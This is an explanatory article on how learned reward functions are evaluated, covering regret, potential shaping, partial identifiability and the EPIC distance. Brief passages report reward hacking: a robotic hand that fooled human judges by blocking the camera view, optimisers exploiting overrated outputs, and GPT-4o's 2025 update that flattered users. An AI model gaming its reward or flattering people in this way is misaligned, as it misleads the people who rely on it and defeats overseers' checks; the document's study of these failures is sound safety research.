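# How learned reward functions are evaluated and interpreted

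## What is a learned reward function, and what could it mean for one to be good?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome of a task, with higher numbers for better results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the reward function sets the goal, and the system learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. A programmer can use the score as the reward in a video game, but nobody knows how to write the rule for most things that people want done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the user.

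A learned reward function is one answer to this difficulty. A machine-learning system infers the scoring rule from human demonstrations, comparisons or labels, and a second system then learns to maximise the inferred score. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots and games, and developers use it on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An error in the inferred rule can affect the behaviour of any system trained on it. To catch such errors, one must first define them, and there are at least four candidate definitions.

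### States, policies, return and regret

Suppose a delivery robot is holding a parcel in the hall of an office building. It can put the parcel in a locker, drop it in a bin, or go to the stairs. From the stairs, it can continue to the reception desk or return to the hall. Nothing further happens after a delivery.

The places are *states*, written s, and the moves are *actions*, written a. The true reward R(s, a, s') depends on the state the robot leaves, the action it takes and the state s' it reaches. Here R is 10 for arriving at the desk, 6 for arriving at the locker and 0 otherwise. The states, actions and reward, together with the probabilities of where the robot starts and where each action leads and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, form a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.

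A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The discount factor makes later reward count for less, so that the *return* of a course of events is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the desk route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the locker has a return of 6, and the bin has a return of 0. When chance is involved, we average the return over the possible sequences of events and write this expected return as J(π).

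*Regret* is the true return lost by following one policy instead of another with a higher true return. A robot that always uses the locker has a regret of 9 − 6 = 3 against the best policy, and one that always uses the bin has a regret of 9. When the robot has trained on a learned reward, R̂, its regret is the true return lost by training on R̂ instead of the true reward, R. Calculating regret requires R, which is usually unavailable outside toy problems and benchmarks.

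### Where learned rewards come from

The robot's owner may recognize a good delivery without being able to write down R, so R̂ has to be learned from something the owner can supply.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The key problem is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Similarly, if an owner carries every parcel to the desk, we can infer that the desk is best, but not whether the locker is better than the bin. Ng and Russell propose choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the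 alternatives. This is sensible, but the demonstrations give no reason to think that the chosen reward is the expert's actual one.

Comparisons carry more information about the options the expert would never take. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They found that in some domains people give comparisons more easily than absolute scores. To turn the answers into a reward they used the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests. It says that if two items have scores r(A) and r(B), then

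P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In Christiano and colleagues' version the score of a clip is the plain sum of the predicted rewards in it, without discounting. The desk delivery sums to 10 and the locker delivery to 6, so the model predicts that the owner will choose the desk with probability σ(4), about 98%. Training adjusts R̂ until such predictions fit the recorded choices. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, since people make slips however large the difference. With at most about five hours of human time per task, most of the original tasks were learnable without access to the real reward.

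The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change any predicted choice. The data therefore cannot determine which score should count as zero.

Direct labels are the remaining source. A person or an automatic checker labels one output at a time, either as correct or incorrect or with a rating, and R̂ learns to predict the label.

For language models, the learned reward is usually itself a neural network, called a *reward model*. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual construction: take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train on pairs of responses to the same prompt by minimising

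−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

Because the two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, the data don't determine how scores compare across prompts. A model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question without changing the training loss.

The textbook also describes two other types of reward model, both trained on labels. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, judged only by the final result. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

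The same formal set-up covers text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A reward model that judges whole responses gives zero reward until the last token, where it gives its full score. The survey also covers *generative* reward models, which use the language model's ability to produce text. Some compute a score from the probability of a token such as "yes", while others write a critique of the response and then a verdict. A written critique is easier for a person to inspect than a bare number, but if training checks only the verdict, a model can get full reward for a right verdict with a bad argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this kind of training from training that also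 checks the critique.

### Different numbers, same best policies

Two reward functions can differ at almost every step and still have the same best policies. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policies stay the best under *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Φ can be any function that gives a number, called a "potential", to each state.

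The proof takes one line of algebra. Along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the next term, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. So every policy's return changes by the same amount, and, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the whole ordering of policies stays the same, not just which ones are best.

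In the office building, let Φ be 2 in the hall, 10 on the stairs and 0 elsewhere. The reward for going from the hall to the stairs is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the reward for going from the stairs to the desk is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so the shaped reward comes from reaching the stairs rather than from the delivery. Yet the returns of the desk, locker and bin routes are 7, 4 and −2, each 2 below its old value.

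The robot gains nothing by going back and forth to collect the 7 repeatedly, because it loses 8.2 each time it turns back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop may carry a positive shaping reward, but the discounted total is the same for every policy. A bonus without this structure can make looping worthwhile. If the robot received 7 for each arrival at the stairs and lost nothing for leaving, pacing forever would return about 36.8, compared with 16 for going straight to the desk. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, describes a real case in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because of a badly designed bonus for progress.

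*Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number too, so the order of returns stays the same. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two rewards equivalent if potential shaping and positive rescaling can turn one into the other. Such rewards have the same best policies however the environment behaves. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding anything other than potential shaping to a reward can change the best policy in some environment.

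If the environment is fixed and known, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) allows one further change, which is to move reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. A reward of 12 for heads and 0 for tails is then equivalent to a reward of 6 for both, provided the coin stays fair.

### Four things "good" may mean

The table compares the true reward with three candidates for R̂: the shaped reward just described, one that swaps the values of locker and bin, and one that swaps the values of desk and locker.

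| Reward | Hall → stairs | Stairs → hall | Stairs → desk | Hall → locker | Hall → bin | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Desk |
| Shaped | 7 | −8.2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | Desk |
| Locker and bin swapped | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | Desk |
| Desk and locker swapped | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Locker |

The simplest requirement for R̂ is that it give the same numbers as R. By Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences across the five steps), the shaped reward is 15.0 from R, the locker–bin swap 8.5 and the desk–locker swap 5.7. This ranking is the reverse of what one would want, since the shaped reward is harmless and the desk–locker swap, the closest to R, immediately sends the parcel to the wrong place. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem is general. Multiplying R by a huge constant makes the distance huge without changing the ordering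 of policies, while a tiny multiple of R is very close to its own negative even though the two order policies in opposite ways.

A better requirement, then, is the *same ranking of policies*. Only the shaped reward passes. Researchers test for this without listing every policy by rewriting each reward in a standard form in which equivalent rewards become identical, which is called canonicalisation. But a reward fails if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if nobody would ever use either, so in practice researchers need to measure how far off a ranking is.

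For language models there is normally no R to compare with, and the usual test is *agreement with people's judgements*, the share of pairs in which R̂ gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. The shaped reward ranks all three possible pairs of finished deliveries correctly, and each of the swapped rewards ranks two correctly. The two swapped rewards therefore get the same score on this test, although one leads to the desk and the other to the locker. A reward that ranks policies perfectly can also lose marks. Suppose the owner compares two one-step clips, one ending at the locker and one on the stairs. The true reward gives them 6 and 0, while the shaped reward gives them 4 and 7. An owner who judges by the true reward would disagree with the shaped reward, but one who regards reaching the stairs as progress would agree with it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human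 feedback may contain helpful shaping of this kind, which could explain why it sometimes trained agents better than the real reward did.

Last, one may care only about *good behaviour once optimised*, which means low regret. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly accept this standard. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs close to the expert's when measured by that unknown reward. In the office building, the locker–bin swap also has zero regret, because the robot still goes to the desk.

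When someone closes the stairs, the robot trained on the locker–bin swap starts putting parcels in the bin, with a regret of 6, the worst possible. Gleave and colleagues use a similar case to show that a robot can behave correctly even when its learned reward is wrong. The desk–locker swap, which had a regret of 3 before the stairs closed, now has none. Behaviour depends on the reward, the environment and how strongly the optimiser searches. A stronger search finds outcomes on which R̂ had no data, and there the true reward can fall while the learned score climbs (overoptimisation). Low regret may be enough for one robot in a building that will never change, but a reward meant for reuse elsewhere also has to get the ranking right.

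Each of these four senses has its own methods, and the field has no measure that everyone feels obliged to report. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described sciences in this condition in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Before Newton, he wrote, students of light belonged to competing schools, with no standard set of methods or phenomena that every writer had to use and explain. Kuhn's term for a field is *pre-paradigmatic* while it lacks a shared achievement that settles which problems count and what a solution looks like. He thought the members of those early schools were scientists and that Newton built on what they had found, so the term does not imply that the work is poor.

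## Why is it hard to tell whether a reward was learned correctly?

People usually learn a reward because nobody can write the true one down, so they can't check the learned reward by comparing the two. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have several ways to judge a learned reward when they know the true one, but that in most real uses they don't know it.

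Researchers can test reward learning on a simulated user, whose true reward function they know. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe the usual practice in human–robot interaction, in which researchers choose a reward function, have a simulated person answer questions according to it, and see how well an algorithm recovers it from the answers. This provides a right answer, but only for a person who behaves as the simulation assumes. Even when the true reward function is known, it is surprisingly hard to say how good the learned one is.

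### Training a policy and watching what it does

The oldest test is the *rollout method*, in which researchers train a policy on R̂ and look at recorded runs ("rollouts") of its behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trace it to the first work on inverse reinforcement learning. The method is appealing because people ultimately care about behaviour.

Testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it can make a correct reward look wrong, because reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward is perfect. If a newly trained robot drops parcels in the bin, its owner can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training went badly. According to Casper and colleagues, the outcome may depend on the training algorithm, the design of the policy network, the amount of computation and other settings, and nobody knows which of these matter most. Each reward also needs its own training run, which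 is expensive.

The more worrying error is judging a learned reward to be correct when it is wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the reward appears correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the same agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

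A rollout tests only which state the learned reward ranks highest. With ten states instead of three, 362,880 different rankings put the right state first, and all of them would pass. Testing in a changed environment helps, because blocking the way to A would have exposed the mistake. But the tester has to think of the right change, and a test in one altered building doesn't show whether the reward would work in another.

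A learned reward is also harder to evaluate when it is trained together with the policy, as often happens with human feedback. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found rewards that could not train a new policy from scratch, in experiments on small tabular problems and simulated control tasks. Checking only the policy trained alongside the reward may miss this failure, so the paper recommends more tests that train a new policy.

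### Comparing the numbers

When R is available, one can skip the training and measure the numerical distance between R and R̂, but this distance can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the office building example, multiplying the true reward by ε = 0.01 makes the desk worth 0.1 and the locker 0.06. The Euclidean distance between εR and −εR is only about 0.23, yet under −εR the bin becomes the best place for a parcel and the desk the worst. R and 2R are 11.7 apart, even though they lead to identical behaviour.

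An obvious repair is to ignore the scale and compare only directions. EPIC and STARC, two distances designed for reward functions, both remove the scale before comparing. Researchers in human–robot interaction have a simpler version, because they usually assume that the reward of a trajectory T is a weighted sum of a few known features:

R(T, w) = w · φ(T)

Here φ(T) lists the features, such as the length of the path, and the weights w express how much the user cares about each. Learning the reward means estimating w. The *alignment* between the estimated weights w' and the user's weights w is the cosine of the angle between them,

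α = (w' · w) / (‖w'‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways, however small they are.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora asked whether a high alignment means that the robot will behave well. They sorted the common measures into two main classes. *Parameter-based* measures, including alignment and the mean squared error of the weights, compare w' with w. *Reward-based* measures evaluate how much reward the user would give the trajectory that the robot plans with w'. These include regret and *relative reward*, the share of the best achievable reward that the robot collects.

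Parameter-based measures don't account for the planner that turns weights into trajectories, so they don't show how much an error in the weights worsens those trajectories. Reward-based measures do show this, but only for the task being tested. A robot that has learned to carry dishes around one kitchen may do badly in another.

Their smallest example shows both problems. A robot drives at constant speed along curved paths, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride. Two estimates of the weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

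| Weights (length, smoothness) | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment can't separate the two estimates. Regret can, but it favours one of them for the first destination and the other for the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that for any alignment below a perfect 1, the reward lost can be arbitrarily large. They also showed that if the relative reward in training is only known to be above some threshold below 1, there are test tasks where nothing better than zero can be guaranteed. This is because a slight change in the weights can change behaviour abruptly. For example, a robot may take the same long way round an obstacle for a whole range of weights, then suddenly switch to the other side once the weight on path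 length is high enough.

Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also ran experiments on three planning problems: a mobile robot that avoids people, a driving simulator and a robot arm that serves drinks. In each of 40 random draws, they sampled 100 weight vectors, treating some as users and all 100 as possible estimates. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41 for the mobile robot and 0.45 for each of the others. Individual cases varied widely, from −0.3 to 0.96 for the mobile robot. For one of its users, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 yielded less than a quarter of the relative reward on a normalised scale.

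The average correlation between results on one task and results on another was 0.44 for the mobile robot, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the driving result weak, which seems a little harsh. Its rank correlation, which measures only whether better estimates in one task are also better in the other, averaged 0.76. A test on one task therefore gives some evidence about results on another, but how much depends on the task.

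These experiments used random reward estimates rather than learned ones, and a real algorithm might produce different kinds of errors. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that their planning problems were simple, and they leave open how severe the problem is in complex settings. They mainly suggest testing on several tasks and choosing some of them adversarially, to find those where the estimate does worst.

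### Testing on held-out data

All of the measures so far need either the true reward or a trained policy, but the standard test in machine learning needs neither. Researchers train R̂ on some of the human judgements and count how often it predicts the rest correctly. Accuracy benchmarks for reward models work on this principle.

As Skalse and colleagues explain, such a test can only show that the reward is accurate on the kind of data in the test set. Optimising the reward then changes the data, because a policy trained to score highly will produce outputs that were rare or absent in the data people judged. Some of those outputs will score highly because R̂ overrates them.

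A reward model can do well on a test set and still fail when a system searches for high-scoring answers. Suppose it scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. A test set of 500 answers has about a 61% chance of containing no such answer, and if it contains one, the measured error rate is still only 0.2%. But if a system writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that it keeps a bad one. With the same reward model and 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99%.

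Casper and colleagues describe the usual solution as collecting fresh judgements on the policy's new outputs as training proceeds, but it is hard to choose how often to update R̂. If developers update it too rarely, the policy moves into regions where the reward is unreliable, and if they update it too often, they waste information in the labels they already have. The new data can also be unbalanced, because when R̂ underrates some kind of behaviour, the policy stops producing it and people no longer see examples that would correct the mistake.

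### What the data cannot settle

Some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how much data is collected, a problem known as *partial identifiability*. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out which rewards remain possible given unlimited demonstrations. The answer depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions.

Perfect demonstrations can't settle the full ranking of policies, except in the tiniest environments. Oddly, a demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative. A common model of such a person is *Boltzmann rationality*:

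P(a in state s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a'))

Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions a'. β controls how reliably the person picks better actions. For an owner in the hall of the office building, the values are 9 for heading to the desk, 6 for the locker and 0 for the bin. With β = 0.5, she chooses the desk 81% of the time, the locker 18% and the bin about 1%. Because she makes the locker mistake more often than the bin mistake, an observer can infer that the locker is better than the bin. The observer couldn't learn this from a perfect demonstrator, who would always choose the desk.

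Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves only two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. The behaviour stays the same under potential shaping, and also when reward is shifted among an action's possible results without changing the average. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

This ambiguity stops being harmless when the environment changes. In the fair coin example from the previous section, a reward of 1,000,006 for heads and −999,994 for tails averages 6, so it can't be distinguished from a flat reward of 6 with any amount of data from that coin. If the coin now lands heads 50.1% of the time, the average under this reward jumps to 2,006, and a robot trained on it would give up almost anything for a flip. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change to the environment, however small, some of the rewards that fit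 the old data are as far apart as possible in the new environment, as measured by a STARC distance. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

These results show that a learned reward isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new environment. They don't show that a typical one will fail, and an algorithm with any preference for small numbers would be unlikely to choose a reward of a million for heads. But if the learned reward does carry over, the reason is the algorithm's built-in preferences or luck, and we can't determine which from the data.

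### When people don't behave as the algorithm assumes

In the cases so far, the algorithm had a correct model of the person. In practice the model is always somewhat wrong, or *misspecified*, and some errors matter much more than others.

Getting β wrong is fairly harmless. If the algorithm assumes β = 1 for the owner above, it infers values of 4.5, 3 and 0 instead of 9, 6 and 0, but their order stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only error a Boltzmann-rational model is robust to if the goal is to rank all policies correctly. If the goal is only to find the best policies, it is enough that the person chooses the best actions most often in every state. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any error.

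An error about patience does more damage. Suppose the owner is in a hurry and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the algorithm assumes 0.9. The desk takes two steps to reach, so from the hall it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, and she tends to choose the locker, worth 6. If the algorithm is given only her choices in the hall and assigns reward only to deliveries, it infers that arriving at the desk is worth 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6, because it attributes the effect of her impatience to a lower reward for the desk. A robot using this reward would pick the locker if it started one step from both, although she values the desk at 10.

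If the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are wrong by any amount, there is no general guarantee that the error in the learned reward will be below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. This is troubling because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and behavioural science suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

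Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which they found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. So a more accurate model of human psychology should help in practice, even without a guarantee.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm can't learn both a person's habits and their reward from a single stream of behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. Someone who always goes to the desk may want to be there and be good at getting what they want, or they may want to avoid it and consistently fail. The behaviour fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data.

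Comparisons have similar problems. In an example adapted from a survey by Casper and colleagues, an evaluator compares plain answers with subtle ones. Plain answers are always worth 1 to the evaluator. The evaluator sees a value of 10 in 40% of subtle answers but overlooks the value of the other 60% and counts them as 0. Plain answers therefore win most of the comparisons, and the learned reward ranks them higher, even though subtle answers are worth more on average. People also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three language-model projects, and note that current techniques treat such differences as noise.

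### One signal for training and testing

If the developers now check that reward on held-out comparisons from the same evaluators, it will do well, because the evaluators overlook the same things in the test as they did in training. Training a policy and asking the evaluators to judge its answers won't reveal what they overlook either. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is both the training signal and the test signal for a reward model, so failures in training and testing will tend to occur together.

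A robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from flat images. Instead, it learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. More judgements from the same angle would have made the reward seem correct, but a second camera view would have revealed the error.

Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. Where no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could group similar models trained with different techniques or data. They suggest that larger groups are more likely to be right because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but reward models trained on the judgements of people who all saw the same flat images could form a large group and still be wrong.

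OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case that comes close to this. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and judged the results partly by the same kind of ratings, which looked good.

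The ratings were only part of the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its early view was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who spent time talking to the model and said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the trial users liked the model, and began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete.

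## How can two reward functions be compared without training an agent?

Rollouts are slow and sometimes misleading, and distances between raw reward values are a poor guide to behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed a method that avoids both problems, and they believed it was the first to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. In a talk on the work, they argued that because researchers in this area learn rewards rather than policies, they should evaluate rewards.

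*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) compares two reward functions by first putting each in canonical form, which removes any potential-based shaping. It then measures how well the two canonical forms correlate.

### Removing the shaping

EPIC's canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The lowercase letters stand for the step in question, and the capitals for random states and a random action. The tester chooses how to draw these, drawing S and S' independently from the same distribution. E means the average over the draws. The second term adds the discounted average reward for leaving s', the third subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and the last subtracts the discounted average reward over all the draws.

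Suppose we add the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. Let m be the average potential Φ of a randomly drawn state. Each term of the formula then changes as follows.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S') | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S, A, S') | −γ²m + γm |

The second term cancels the potential of the state the agent reaches, and the third cancels the potential of the state it leaves. These two terms leave multiples of m, which the last term removes. The changes add up to zero, so a reward and its shaped version have the same canonical form.

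The last term is the same for every step, and adding a constant does not change the correlation in the second stage. The term can therefore be left out in practice, as *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) points out.

In canonical form, the average reward for leaving any state is zero, so a step's reward measures how it compares with a random step from the same state.

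### Measuring the distance

The second stage takes the *Pearson correlation*, ρ, between the two canonical forms. This is the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ, so EPIC ignores scale as well as shaping.

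An example with two states, x and y, can be worked through by hand. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, all steps have equal weight, and γ = 0.5. The reward R_A is 1 when the next state is y and 0 when it is x. R_B adds shaping to R_A, with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2.

| Step | R_A | R_B | C(R_A) | C(R_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x → y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
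| y → x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y → y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under R_B, the step from x to y has a reward of 2. The average reward for leaving x is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, the average for leaving y is −1, and the overall average is 0. The step's canonical reward is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5.

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.71, so without the first stage their Pearson distance would be about 0.38, even though the two rewards always lead to the same behaviour. The canonical columns are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. A reward that instead gives 1 for moving to x has the canonical form 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and its EPIC distance from R_A is 1.

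### Choosing which steps to compare

In the example, all steps count equally. In general, the tester has to choose a *coverage distribution*, a weighted list of situations over which to compute the correlation. The tester also chooses the distributions of random states and actions for the canonical form. Gleave and colleagues usually derived these from the coverage distribution.

The choice of which steps to compare the rewards on matters because two rewards may agree in one region and differ in another. In their talk, Gleave and colleagues warned that narrow coverage overestimates similarity, because it leaves out places where the rewards differ, while broad coverage underestimates it. Very broad coverage gives weight to differences on steps that no agent will ever take. They recommend covering all the steps that could plausibly happen.

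Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, named Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best policy, so somebody watching a trained agent could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, for a penalty of 1, to avoid the middle row, where a slip could incur a penalty of 4. Comparing the rewards directly reveals a difference, with an EPIC distance of 0.27. Sparse and Dense, another pair on the same grid, look quite different but have a distance of 0 because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other.

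EPIC can compare rewards independently of the environment because the canonical form doesn't depend on where actions lead. But it therefore evaluates rewards on steps that are impossible in the training environment, such as a delivery robot jumping from a locker to the reception desk. Gleave and colleagues included these steps deliberately, since a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another.

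*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC gives inaccurate values because it evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution. This seems right for neural networks. A network trained on walking robots will return a reward for a robot that teleports, but nothing in the training data makes that reward meaningful, and EPIC uses it to compute the canonical form of the reward for ordinary steps.

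A related problem is that EPIC's averages can have many missing entries when researchers have only a record of rewards and can't query the function. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

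An experiment showed the effect using eight states, a reward of 1 for every step, and random shaping with potentials of up to 20 in either direction. EPIC should give a step the same canonical reward whatever the shaping, and over 1,000 simulations it did so when no transitions were missing. With about 33% of the transitions missing, the canonical reward had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with about 77% missing, 7.36. The variation left by the shaping, which EPIC is supposed to remove, was then much larger than the reward itself.

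### From distance to regret

A distance between rewards is useful only if it says something about behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that follows π_B, the best policy for R_B, when the true reward is R_A. The agent's regret compared with π_A, the best policy for R_A, satisfies

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ (16K‖R_A‖₂ / (1 − γ)) × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)

J_A is the expected return under R_A, and ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of its values. K measures how well the coverage distribution fits the two policies. At every moment, the probability that either policy takes a given step must be at most K times the weight of that step in the coverage distribution. For example, if a policy has a 50% chance of taking a step whose weight is 1%, K must be at least 50. If a policy may take a step with zero weight, no value of K is large enough, so the theorem doesn't apply.

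The proof starts from the fact that if two rewards differ by d on average over the coverage distribution, they differ by at most Kd on average over the steps of a covered policy. Replacing one reward with the other therefore changes the policy's discounted return by at most Kd / (1 − γ). Comparing π_A with π_B involves two such changes, one for each policy, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the average difference between the normalised canonical rewards into an EPIC distance gives another factor of 2, and returning to the original scale of R_A gives a factor of 4, so the product is 16.

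The bound depends on the environment only through K, so it also applies to untested environments, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps the two policies would take there. A rollout doesn't guarantee anything about untested environments. Another version of the bound covers continuous states and actions, but it requires the rewards to change smoothly.

In practice the bound is very loose. For a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000. If R_A is always either 1 or −1, its root mean square is 1 and regret can never exceed 2 / (1 − γ). The theorem improves on this limit only if the EPIC distance is below 1 / (8K), which is about 0.000003 when K is 40,000. Even if K were 1, its smallest possible value, the distance would have to be below 0.125. So the theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance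 does, but it rarely gives a useful limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues later proved that no distance built like EPIC provides the stronger guarantee on regret that they call soundness.

A large distance also does not guarantee a large regret, and no distance between rewards could guarantee this in every environment. For example, if the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero, even between opposite rewards.

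### Two other distances

As nobody had an established method to compare with EPIC, Gleave and colleagues constructed two themselves.

*Episode return correlation* (ERC) calculates the return of each complete run in a collection under both rewards, then finds the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Comparing returns is natural because agents maximise return. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of the same quantities. ERC works if all runs start in the same state and end in the same state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount.

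When the starting state varies, shaping changes the returns by different amounts. In the two-state world, suppose that each run starts in x or y with equal probability and makes random moves forever. Shaping doesn't change the return of runs that start in x, but it subtracts 2 from the return of runs that start in y. The correlation between the returns under R_A and R_B is then only 0.5, and the ERC distance is 0.5, although the rewards are equivalent. Larger potentials can make the starting state dominate the returns and can push the distance between any two rewards close to 0 or 1.

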